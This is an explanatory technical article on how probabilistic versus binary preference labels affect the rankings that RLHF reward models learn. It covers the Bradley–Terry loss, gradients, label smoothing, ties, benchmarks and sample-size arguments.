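# Probabilistic and binary preference labels: how they affect the ranking a reward model learns

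## What does a reward model learn from comparisons, and what is a probabilistic label?

A reward model is a neural network that gives each output of a language model a single score. Developers train it on comparisons, in which annotators choose the better of two outputs for the same prompt. Training adjusts the reward model until chosen outputs tend to score higher than rejected ones. Developers then use the scores in place of human judgment to train the language model. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

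A comparison can be labeled in two ways. A hard label records only which output won, as a 0 or a 1. A soft label is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the first output is preferred. The same training loss works with both, so a developer can switch from one to the other without changing the rest of the training. The switch may change how the reward model ranks new outputs, and later training uses that ranking.

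### Why training uses comparisons

Reward models exist because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) faced the same difficulty with simulated robots and Atari games. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which clip was better. In some domains people found this easier than giving a numerical score, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning what they wanted. People usually answered in three to five seconds, and about an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

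For language models, Lambert (2025) adds in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, for both people and AI models. Some projects collect ratings of single answers, such as a score from 1 to 5, but most train on relative judgments. A relative judgment only requires the chosen output to be better than the other one, so both may be wrong.

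Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. The size of the scores matters here as well as their order, because the algorithm weighs them against the penalty. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to one prompt and the system returns the answer with the highest score, so nothing matters except which answer comes out on top. (Rejection sampling makes the same kind of selection and then trains the language model on the winners.)

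Reward models are no longer the only source of training signal. When a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, developers often reward correctness directly. They still use preferences for other tasks. Lambert describes the last training stage of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 as a mix of checkable problems and reward models for general preferences.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn scores from choices, a developer needs an assumption that connects the two. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores of outputs A and B, and call the difference $\Delta = r_A - r_B$ the reward gap. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that

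$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}.$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88.

The idea is much older than language models. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed placing things on a scale according to how often people judge one to exceed another. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented the logistic version in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s. In *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (2005), Burges, Shaked and colleagues used target probabilities for pairs to train RankNet, a neural network that orders search results. Christiano and colleagues later applied the same mathematics to reward models.

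The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. The model also gives probabilities for pairs that nobody has compared. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.6, and B to C with probability 0.6. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain, so the odds of A over C are 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 0.69. Burges and colleagues proved more generally that, for any list of items, the probabilities for neighbours in the list determine the probability for every other pair.

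Real preferences may not fit this formula. A majority of annotators can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle, so training settles on a compromise. People also make careless mistakes on easy pairs, but the formula gives such mistakes almost no probability when the gap between the scores is large. Christiano and colleagues allowed for these mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95 however large the gap.

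### The loss, for any label between 0 and 1

In the usual design, developers take a language model and add a small layer that outputs one number, the score. They then need a loss, a quantity that measures how badly the current scores fit the labels and that training reduces step by step. Let $z$ be the label, with $z = 1$ if A won and $z = 0$ if B won. The cross-entropy loss for the pair is

$$L(z, \Delta) = -z \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1 - z) \log\bigl(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\bigr).$$

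Set $z = 1$ and the second term disappears. What remains is

$$L(1, \Delta) = -\log \sigma(\Delta) = \log\bigl(1 + e^{-\Delta}\bigr),$$

which is the standard hard-label loss that Lambert gives for reward models. Setting $z = 0$ gives its mirror image, $\log(1 + e^{\Delta})$. The hard-label loss is therefore a special case, and nothing in the formula prevents $z$ from being 0.6 or 0.93.

In practice, intermediate values other than 0.5 have mostly gone unused. When a person called two clips equally good, Christiano and colleagues gave each clip half the weight, which amounts to $z = 0.5$, and they dropped pairs that the person could not compare. *RENEW* (2026), which uses preferences to repair learned simulations of an environment, still describes RLHF with labels of 0, 1 and 0.5. Burges and colleagues had suggested in 2005 that target probabilities could be measured by collecting several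 human preferences for each pair, but their own experiments used only 0 and 1, except for one test of ties.

That test used artificial data. Adding the tied pairs enlarged the training set by about a fifth and changed the share of test pairs ranked correctly by at most 0.2 percentage points. This is weak evidence about soft labels in general, because a tie in that data meant that a fixed formula had put two items in the same bin out of six. A label of 0.5 therefore did not reflect any disagreement between judges.

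### Three ways to record a split vote

Suppose ten annotators compare outputs A and B, and six choose A. A developer can turn this vote into a label in three ways.

A sampled hard label is one annotator's vote, which is what developers get when they collect a single judgment per pair. On this pair, it favours A six times in ten and B four times in ten. A majority hard label rounds the vote share to 0 or 1, so it always favours A here. A soft label keeps the share itself, 0.6. The table gives the loss for each label when the reward model already predicts 0.6 for the pair.

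| Label | Value of z | Loss when the model predicts 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled hard label | 1 (six times in ten) or 0 (four times in ten) | 0.51 or 0.92; 0.67 on average |
| Majority hard label | 1 | 0.51 |
| Soft label | 0.6 | 0.67 |

The sampled and soft labels give the same average loss because the loss is linear in $z$. Averaging the loss over many single votes therefore gives the same result as using the average vote as the label. The two labels differ in how much the loss varies from one draw to the next. The majority label is a different target because it has the same value for a 6–4 split as for a unanimous vote.

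A vote share is only an estimate. If 60% of all possible annotators prefer A, a panel of ten will give B a majority about 17% of the time and split evenly about 20% of the time. A language model acting as a judge can also supply the probability for a soft label.

Vote shares also differ from preference strength, which is how much better one output is than another. If ten annotators all find A very slightly better than B, A's vote share is 1. The Bradley–Terry model uses a single quantity, the reward gap, to account for both vote share and strength. Some projects ask annotators about strength through graded labels such as "slightly better" or "much better". Lambert describes scales with five and eight levels, and notes that developers have commonly reduced the answers to a binary signal before training, which removes the information about strength.

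### Measuring the order

The most common measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs not used in training for which the model gives the preferred output the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. The best possible result depends on how the test pairs were labeled. If the label for the 6–4 pair above is one randomly chosen vote, a reward model that correctly puts A first has only a 60% chance of matching it. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the highest achievable accuracy on older preference test sets at 60 to 70% because annotators disagree, so a score of 68% on such a set could be close to the best possible.

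Kendall's tau compares two complete orders of the same outputs. It equals the number of pairs that both orders arrange the same way minus the number they arrange in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. For example, a reward model might rank four outputs B, A, C, D when their true order is A, B, C, D. It gets five of the six pairs right, so its pairwise accuracy is 0.83 and its tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. With no ties and every pair counted, tau is twice the accuracy minus one. Tau requires a full reference order, but accuracy can be calculated from only some labelled pairs.

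A ranking is stable if it changes little when developers retrain the model on a fresh sample of comparisons. Tau between the two resulting orders can measure this, but the accuracy of one trained model on one test set does not. To choose useful questions for people, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors, each on its own resample of the same comparisons, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Such resampling is only a partial test of stability, because it can repeat or omit a vote but cannot replace it with the vote another annotator would have cast. A stable ranking can also be a poor one, since a reward model that always ranked longer answers higher would be perfectly stable.

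A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often outputs win, which is a separate question from whether it ranks them in the right order. For example, among the pairs where a calibrated model predicts 0.7 for the first output, that output wins about 70% of the time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the first output wins and 0 if it loses. Lower scores are better. Better calibration lowers the score, and so does separating likely winners from unlikely ones.

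A reward model's calibration can change without any change in its ranking. Suppose a model correctly predicts 0.6 for the 6–4 pair, and all its scores are then multiplied by ten. The outputs stay in the same order, so accuracy and tau do not change, but the prediction for the pair rises to 0.98 and its expected Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.39. A model can also be perfectly calibrated without ranking the outputs at all. If it gives every output the same score, it predicts 0.5 for every pair, which is perfectly calibrated when the outputs appear in random order. An experiment in which soft labels improve calibration therefore does not establish that they improve the ranking.

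### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Two benchmarks common in this literature both measure how well a reward model ranks answers. RewardBench measures how often the model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, across 2,985 prompts. Its sections cover ordinary chat, harder chat with trick questions and subtle differences, safety, and reasoning, including mathematics and code. Lambert and colleagues picked pairs with a subtle but checkable reason for the preference, such as a bug in one of two programs. They also included older preference test sets in the average, at half weight because those sets are noisy. The best open model in their paper scored 89.0 overall, with 96.9 on chat and 76.8 on hard chat.

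*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test than the original RewardBench, and models score about 20 points lower on it. In five of its six domains (factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety and focus), the reward model has to pick the one right answer among four, so guessing earns 25%. This format may explain part of the drop, because a model that got each pair right 90% of the time, independently, would put the right answer above all three wrong ones only 73% of the time. The highest-scoring model in the paper averaged 84.1. It scored 98.4 on focus, which tests whether an answer stays on topic, and 66.3 on precise instruction following, which tests constraints such as avoiding the letter "u".

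Both benchmarks largely leave out pairs that divide annotators, which is where soft and majority labels differ most. For the factuality domain, Malik and colleagues kept an answer only if two language-model judges agreed on whether it was accurate. The sixth domain, Ties, comes closest to filling this gap, with questions that have many equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the difference in score between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

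## How does a soft label change what the model learns from each pair?

Training adjusts a reward model using the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the scores change. The gradient for a single pair accounts for most of the differences between hard and soft labels.

### The push on the reward gap

The loss depends on the two scores only through the reward gap Δ, so it is enough to differentiate with respect to Δ. The logistic function has the derivative σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), and therefore

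$$\frac{d}{d\Delta}\log\sigma(\Delta) = 1-\sigma(\Delta), \qquad \frac{d}{d\Delta}\log\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr) = -\sigma(\Delta).$$

Putting both into the cross-entropy loss gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta} = -z\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr) + (1-z)\,\sigma(\Delta) = \sigma(\Delta) - z.$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the gap changes in proportion to $z - \sigma(\Delta)$, the label minus the predicted probability. We call this difference the push. A positive push raises A's score and lowers B's, and a negative push does the reverse. In a neural network, all scores depend on the same weights, so training on one pair also shifts the scores of other outputs.

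The push is zero when the prediction equals the label, which happens at a gap of

$$\Delta^* = \log\frac{z}{1-z}.$$

This target gap is 0.41 for a label of 0.6. A label of 1 has no finite target, because the gradient with respect to the gap has magnitude 1 − σ(Δ), which shrinks as the gap widens but never reaches zero.

If the gap is 1, the model predicts a 0.73 probability that A is better. A label of 0.6 then gives a push of −0.13 and narrows the gap, even though the label and the prediction are both above 0.5, meaning A is better. A label of 1 gives a push of +0.27 and widens the gap.

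| Label | Target gap | Push at gap 0 (prediction 0.50) | Push at gap 1 (prediction 0.73) | Push at gap 3 (prediction 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.23 | −0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | +0.10 | −0.13 | −0.35 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | +0.40 | +0.17 | −0.05 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | +0.49 | +0.26 | +0.04 |
| 1 | infinite | +0.50 | +0.27 | +0.05 |

At a gap of 0, a label of 0.6 pushes the model in the same direction as a label of 1, but less strongly. The two labels push in opposite directions only once the model's predicted probability exceeds 0.6. A label of 0.99 behaves almost like a hard label over this range of gaps, so most of the practical difference between soft and hard labels comes from contested pairs.

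The same rule applies in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same logistic loss, but calculates the reward gap from how the probabilities of the two outputs have changed since the start of training. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) derives the corresponding weights for DPO. With these weights, updates on hard labels continue until the predicted probability reaches 1, while updates on soft labels stop when it matches the label.

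An infinite target makes sense when everybody prefers A, but a label of 1 often means only that one person did. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that a true preference of 0.8 can easily look like 1 when there are few votes. If 80% of people prefer A, three randomly chosen annotators will all choose it about half the time. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) proved in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that if each output appears in only one pair and the model can adjust every output separately, the best DPO fit to hard labels makes every gap infinite. They consider this setting closer to practice than it looks, because most pairs have only one or a few votes and language models have billions of parameters.

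In practice, reward models learn finite gaps because developers penalize extreme scores or stop training early. The final size of a hard-label gap therefore depends partly on how long training ran, whereas the target for a soft label stays the same. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that the incomplete fit to hard labels makes RLHF more robust than DPO.

### Ordering outputs that nobody compared

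Under the Bradley–Terry model, as Fisch and colleagues note, matching the difference between two rewards is the same as matching the strength of the preference. These strengths can determine the order of two responses that no annotator compared. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.6, and A to C with probability 0.9. The target reward gaps are 0.41 and 2.20, so B's reward should be 2.20 − 0.41 = 1.79 higher than C's. The model therefore predicts that people prefer B to C with probability 0.86.

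If the soft labels are replaced with two hard ones, "A beats B" and "A beats C", the labels fit either order of B and C equally well. If the three scores start equal and can move independently, the scores of B and C fall by the same amount at every step and stay tied. A real network will usually give B and C different scores, but the difference has to come from other training pairs or from what the network had learned earlier.

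Preference strength can affect how a reward model ranks two outputs even if they were never compared with the same third output. For example, in one group of pairs, the losing answer might be slightly wordy and the winner might get 60% of the votes, while in another group, the losing answer contains a factual error and the winner gets 90%. A reward model that fits these shares deducts 0.41 for wordiness and 2.20 for an error, so it ranks a wordy answer above an incorrect one even if it never saw that comparison in training. If every label were rounded to 1, the model could learn that both are faults, but not which is worse.

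B ranks above C under any function that always gives a larger gap a higher probability, not just the logistic function. For example, Thurstone's older model, which uses the normal distribution, gives B a probability of 0.85 over C.

Conflicting tastes are a more serious problem. Suppose 60% of people rank the outputs A, C, B, another 30% rank them B, A, C, and the remaining 10% rank them B, C, A. A again beats B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.9. Both soft labels are exactly right, but they imply that B ranks above C, when 60% of people prefer C to B.

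### Sampled votes and majority labels with unlimited data

When annotators cast many votes on a pair and each vote counts as a hard label, the pushes average out just as the losses do. If 60% of votes go to A and the gap is 1, each vote for A gives a push of +0.27 and each vote for B gives −0.73. The average is −0.13, the same push as from a soft label of 0.6.

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves this in a general form. It assumes that labels are unbiased, meaning that the average label for a pair equals the share of the whole population that prefers the first output. Any two unbiased ways of labeling then give every possible reward model the same expected loss, so the same reward model is best under both. If the true share is 0.8, for example, the label could be 0.8 every time, 1 for 80% of annotators and 0 for the rest, or 1 for 60% and a tie (0.5)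 for the other 40%. The result holds even when the Bradley–Terry model is false and the best reward model can only approximate the true preferences.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that if the Bradley–Terry model is true, training on hard labels converges to the true probabilities as the dataset grows. The statistical argument for accurate soft labels therefore applies to finite datasets, where they can be less noisy targets than hard labels. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes this benefit for models trained on another model's predictions.

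Rounding makes majority hard labels biased. If the vote shares are accurate, 0.6 and 0.99 both become 1, so repeating the same two comparisons will never show which preference was stronger.

Small panels preserve some of the difference, because a close pair sometimes gets the opposite majority. Suppose a new panel of nine annotators votes each time a pair from the three-output example is labeled. A wins the majority over B 73% of the time, so the target gap is 1.01 instead of 0.41. A wins the majority over C 99.9% of the time, so that target gap is 7.02 instead of 2.20. B still ranks above C, but the predicted probability that people prefer B to C rises from 0.86 to more than 0.99.

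*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses this effect in logistic regression, where the score is a weighted sum of features. With *m* annotators per example, training on majority labels inflates the weights by a factor that grows like √*m*, but leaves their relative sizes correct. A model trained on majority labels can therefore rank responses correctly but greatly exaggerate the gaps between their scores.

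Other pairs, especially close ones, supply the information lost when a label is rounded. In the example of wordiness and errors, enough direct comparisons of wordy answers with incorrect ones would show which fault people mind more, even if every label were a majority label. The result of Cheng and colleagues relies on the strong assumptions that all annotators judge by the same weighted sum of features and that those features follow a convenient pattern, such as a normal distribution.

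### A label of 0.5

Developers often throw away close comparisons. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 team collected four levels of preference, treated "significantly better" and "better" as the same, and discarded "slightly better" and "marginally better".

Even a close pair gives the model information. When the label is 0.5, neither output is preferred, but training still moves their scores together, because the push, 0.5 − σ(Δ), is zero only when the scores are equal. If a fourth output, D, ties with B in the earlier example, then D's score should also be 0.41 below A's and 1.79 above C's. Without the tied pair, the labels would not constrain D's score.

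Liu and colleagues tested how ties affect two small reward models, built from Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. They kept the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties. A larger reward model supplied the reference probabilities. The table gives the results for Gemma.

| Share of ties in training | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Cross-entropy against the reference probabilities | Accuracy on RewardBench |
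|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.6% | 6.48 | 83.2% |
| 25% | 94.7% | 0.60 | 84.9% |
| 50% | 95.3% | 0.58 | 82.8% |
| 75% | 95.2% | 0.61 | 82.4% |
| 100% | 48.1% | 0.69 | 49.3% |

The Gemma model trained without ties ordered most pairs correctly, but its score gaps were much too wide. As a result, its cross-entropy was far higher than 0.69, which is what a model would get by predicting 0.5 for every pair. With ties in half the data, the model ordered pairs slightly more accurately and its scores were much less extreme. This gain in accuracy was less reliable on RewardBench, where accuracy rose with 25% ties and fell with 50%. Training only on ties failed completely, because a model can fit every such label by giving all outputs the same score.

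*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* treats the pull towards equality as a drawback in DPO. When two answers are equally good, the soft-label loss still forces the language model to balance their likelihoods, which may cause unnecessary changes. The paper proposes a loss that ignores such pairs. This objection is weaker for a reward model, because equally good outputs should have equal scores. However, if a label of 0.5 means that the annotator could not judge the pair, the loss still pushes the scores together, even though one output may be better.

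### Label smoothing

Label smoothing also produces labels between 0 and 1, but it uses no information about the individual pair. It replaces every 1 with 1 − ε and every 0 with ε, where ε is a small number chosen in advance. With ε = 0.1, "A beats B" and "A beats C" both become 0.9. Both target gaps are then 2.20, so B and C are still tied.

Rearranging the loss makes the difference clear. For any label,

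$$L(z,\Delta) = L(1,\Delta) + (1-z)\,\Delta.$$

The loss for a soft label is thus the loss for a hard label favouring A, plus a penalty for each unit of the reward gap in A's favour. The penalty is 0.4 per unit when the label is 0.6, and 0.01 when it is 0.99. Label smoothing instead applies the same penalty to every pair, ε per unit of the gap in favour of the recorded winner. *GRAM* (2025), which uses smoothing to train a reward model, similarly describes its loss as a Bradley–Terry loss plus a regularization term. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that smoothing subtracts the same ε from every pair's weight in the gradient.

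Smoothing also changes the optimum when the data consist of sampled votes. With ε = 0.1, the average label is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 for the pair with a true probability of 0.6, and 0.82 for the pair at 0.9. The gaps shrink from 0.41 and 2.20 to 0.32 and 1.52, but B still ranks above C.

Chowdhury and colleagues propose a correction for data in which random mistakes reverse a known fraction of the labels. At a 10% error rate, the correction is equivalent to replacing 1 with 1.125 and 0 with −0.125. Averaged over the random mistakes, the new value for each pair equals its correct label, 1 or 0.

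One test of the correction used language models trained to write positive film reviews, with 40% of the preferences reversed at random. A sentiment classifier provided the true reward. Models trained with an ordinary reward model received an average reward of 0.78. Smoothing the reward model's labels raised this to 0.87 and the correction raised it to 0.94, compared with 0.99 for clean data. In DPO, however, smoothing reduced the reward from 0.88 to 0.83, while the correction raised it to 0.99. The test suited the correction because the errors were uniform, as the correction assumes.

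Smoothing can improve a ranking just by reducing overconfidence. In *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), reward models for music learned first from machine-generated labels and then from human preferences. Without smoothing in the first stage, cross-entropy on the human preferences rose substantially, while accuracy changed much less. Adding smoothing and shortening the first stage together raised final accuracy from 75.2% to 77.8% on musicality and from 71.0% to 74.0% on alignment. If an experiment compares soft labels only with hard ones, a gain attributed to information about the pairs may therefore be one that plain smoothing could also have produced. Smoothed labels with the same average confidence would be a fairer baseline.

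Some methods vary the amount of smoothing. *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024) shows that the best amount depends on the pair's true preference probability, which is hard to estimate because each prompt appears only once or a few times in the data. The paper's confidence-aware label smoothing instead groups pairs by the model's forecast and counts how often the human label contradicts the forecast in each group. If human labels contradict 35% of the forecasts near 0.7, the recorded winner of every pair in that group gets a label of 0.65. Two pairs with the same forecast receive the same smoothing, even if annotators would split 6–4 on one and all agree on the other.

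This method does not recover the true probabilities even with unlimited data. Once the model settles, a vote for A on the 60–40 pair becomes a label of 0.6, and a vote for B becomes 0.4. The average label is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so the model predicts 0.52 instead of 0.6. At a true probability of 0.9 it predicts 0.82. The two predictions are in the right order but too close to 0.5. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 and a separate reward model preferred the outputs of their DPO-trained language models to those of a DPO baseline. They did not measure whether the method improves a reward model's ranking.

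Other work also derives soft labels from a model's own predictions. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) gradually replaces each hard label with the probability the reward model currently predicts. *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) shows that learning a distribution over a model's weights automatically smooths the labels of some examples more than others. Neither approach collects more votes. A prediction can draw on similar pairs, so it may be closer to the truth than a single vote, but when the model is wrong about a pair, the new label reinforces the mistake.

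## Why can soft labels settle an order with fewer comparisons?

With unlimited data, single votes and accurate soft labels lead to the same reward model. Soft labels can therefore reduce the number of comparisons needed only by reducing noise. A good soft label gives a much more precise estimate of the preference probability than a single vote does.

### How many votes settle one pair

If a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0, and $p$ is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers A, then a vote has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.6$, the variance is 0.24 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. To get the order right, the developer only has to tell 0.6 from 0.5, but the standard deviation of one vote is almost five times that difference.

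Averaging $n$ independent votes divides the variance by $n$. The majority is right when the average exceeds 0.5. For large $n$ the average roughly follows a normal distribution, so

$$P(\text{majority is right}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{p-0.5}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Since Φ(1.645) = 0.95, a 95% chance of the right order takes

$$n \approx \frac{1.645^2\,p(1-p)}{(p-0.5)^2} = \frac{2.71 \times 0.24}{0.01} \approx 65$$

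votes at $p = 0.6$. The approximation breaks down for very small panels, so the table also gives the smallest odd panel that reaches 95% under the exact binomial distribution.

| Probability of a vote for A | Variance of one vote | Votes for 95%, normal approximation | Votes for 95%, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.25 | 268 | 269 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 65 | 67 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 2 | 3 |

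A panel of 65 is right 94.9% of the time, so the approximation is good at 0.6. The variance changes little across the first three rows, so the vote count rises mainly because the distance from 0.5 shrinks. Halving that distance roughly quadruples the number of votes.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses a stricter standard, a two-sided test at the 5% level that detects a real difference 90% of the time. The test needs about 2.63/(p − 0.5)² votes, or 263 at $p = 0.6$. Contests this close are common. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between answers from two language models, 17.6% of the model pairs with at least 200 votes were within 0.1 of an even split. This percentage comes from comparing whole models over many prompts, so it is only a rough guide to how often two individual answers come close.

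Now suppose that each label is an unbiased estimate of $p$ with a standard deviation of 0.1. When $p = 0.6$, one such label is as informative as an average of 24 votes, because both have a variance of 0.01 ($0.1^2 = 0.24/24$). If its errors are normal, the label falls on the correct side of 0.5 about 84% of the time. Averaging $k$ of these labels reduces the standard deviation to $0.1/\sqrt{k}$, so reaching 95% requires $\sqrt{k} \ge 1.645$, or $k \ge 2.7$, which means three labels.

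At $p = 0.9$ the same soft label is only as precise as nine binary votes (0.09/0.01), and three votes would have settled that pair anyway. Soft labels therefore save the most comparisons on close pairs. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. This is nearly true for three separate panels of annotators, but an AI judge asked three times may repeat the same mistake.

A reward model does not need 65 votes on every pair, because it combines evidence from similar pairs. If people prefer a concise answer to a wordy one with probability 0.6 in each of 65 different pairs, one vote on each pair provides about as much evidence about wordiness as 65 votes on one pair.

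### The theorem on finer labels

Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this advantage, again assuming nothing about the labels except that they are unbiased. They call this assumption the wisdom of the crowd, after Francis Galton's 1907 account of a contest in which 787 guesses of an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound less than the ox weighed. To help graded labels meet the assumption, they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer that output.

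The theorem compares finer labels with coarser ones. A label is finer than another if someone who knew only the fine label could generate the coarse one by adding noise that averages to zero. Formally, the fine label is the conditional expectation of the coarse one.

When the true probability is 0.8, for example, an unbiased label can be 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in the other 40%. Keeping each 1 and replacing each 0.5 with a fair coin flip turns the label into a single vote, which is 1 with probability 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The coin flips add noise without changing the average. A ten-person panel's vote share is also finer than a single vote, because a ballot drawn at random from the panel has the panel's share as its average.

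The theorem measures the effect of this noise by Rademacher complexity, which describes how well a set of possible models can fit a random pattern. Flip a coin for each of the $n$ training pairs to get a random sign $\varepsilon_i$, either +1 or −1. Then find the model $h$ whose losses best match the signs, with high losses on the plus pairs and low losses on the minus pairs. The complexity is the average score of the best match:

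$$\text{Rad} = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_h \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i\, L(z_i, h)\right],$$

where $L(z_i, h)$ is the loss of model $h$ on pair $i$ with label $z_i$. A very flexible set of models scores high, because one of them will match almost any pattern, and this flexibility also allows overfitting. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any set of reward models, a finer label gives a complexity that is no larger than a coarser label gives.

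To prove this, we first hold the pairs and signs fixed. For each model, the sum inside the brackets is linear in the labels, because the cross-entropy loss is linear in $z$. The maximum of these linear functions is convex. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function over a set of points is at least its value at their average. Coarse labels average to the fine label, so their maximum is, on average, at least as large. Averaging over all pairs and signs completes the proof.

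A case with one pair and two candidate models shows the size of the effect. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 and the models predict 0.9 and 0.5. In a case this small, the complexity equals half the average difference between the two models' losses.

| Label | Loss of the model that predicts 0.9 | Loss of the model that predicts 0.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for A (six times in ten) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
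| Vote for B (four times in ten) | 2.30 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| Soft label of 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

Single votes give an average difference of 1.00 and a complexity of 0.50. The soft label gives 0.15. Six in ten single votes give the overconfident model the lower loss, but the soft label always gives the other model the lower loss.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns loss, and a lower loss does not always mean a better order. In this example, the model with the lower loss predicts a tie, so it does not rank A first. If it predicted 0.49 instead, it would rank the pair backwards, but its expected loss would still be lower (0.70 against 0.98) than that of the overconfident model, which has the order right.

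But a loss close enough to the minimum does guarantee the right order. At $p = 0.6$, the lowest possible expected loss is 0.673, and a model that puts B first has a loss of at least 0.693. So if the model's expected loss on this pair is less than 0.02 above the minimum, its order is right. If the average excess over the minimum across a dataset is 0.002, at most a tenth of all pairs can both have a true split of 60–40 or wider and be in the wrong order. Pairs with closer splits can be wrong more often, because each mistake can add less to the loss.

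The theorem also doesn't quantify how much smaller the complexity becomes. Under a standard guarantee, a model's expected loss is, with high probability, at most its training loss plus twice the Rademacher complexity plus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. A smaller complexity lowers this bound, but that doesn't prove the trained model will do better.

The coarse label in the theorem is a sampled vote. The theorem does not cover biased soft labels or majority labels, which are also biased. Cheng and colleagues prove that majority labels can perform better when the model's assumptions are wrong.

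### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Few developers can pay for dozens of votes on each pair, so soft labels often come from another model. Liu and colleagues apply their theorem to this case, called knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's predicted probabilities. They separate the effect into variance and bias.

The variance part favours soft labels. Sampling a vote from a teacher's probability can only add variance, so for any teacher, the probabilities give the student a complexity no larger than sampled votes would. Liu and colleagues extend this result to the original human votes by assuming that, if the teacher were retrained many times on fresh votes, its predictions would average out to the true probabilities. A teacher that has memorized its training labels returns them unchanged, so its student gains nothing over training on those labels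 directly.

An imperfect teacher introduces bias. With unlimited data, one student would fit the teacher's probabilities best, and another would fit the real labels best. The bias is how much higher the first student's loss is on real labels. Collecting more of the teacher's labels does not reduce it.

Mean squared error combines bias and variance, so two sources of labels can have similar mean squared errors but differ in how often they order a pair correctly. Suppose the true preference probability is 0.6 and a teacher always predicts 0.45. Its squared error is 0.0225, about the same as the variance of an 11-vote average, 0.24/11 = 0.022. The majority of 11 votes is right 75% of the time and improves with more votes, but the teacher always gets the order wrong because 0.45 is below 0.5.

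The extra assumption is also optimistic, because it concerns an average over many retrained teachers, whereas a student normally learns from one. If that teacher scores concise answers too low, it will probably do so on many similar pairs, and the student will learn the error as if it were a real preference.

### Fewer pairs or fewer votes?

If each soft label is the average of ten votes, labelling a thousand pairs takes ten thousand votes. Using fewer pairs may be worthwhile when prompts are scarce or outputs are expensive to generate. Whether it also saves human work depends on how well the reward model would have learned from the same votes spread over ten thousand pairs, one vote each. Experiments that hold the number of pairs fixed do not test this. In those of Liu and colleagues, for instance, a larger reward model supplied the probabilities, so finer labels required no extra votes.

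*Understanding Uncertainty Sampling via Equivalent Loss* (2023) shows that, for a fixed number of items, averaging several labels per item gives a Rademacher complexity no larger than using one label per item. The paper notes that this benefit has to be weighed against spending the same money on labelling more items.

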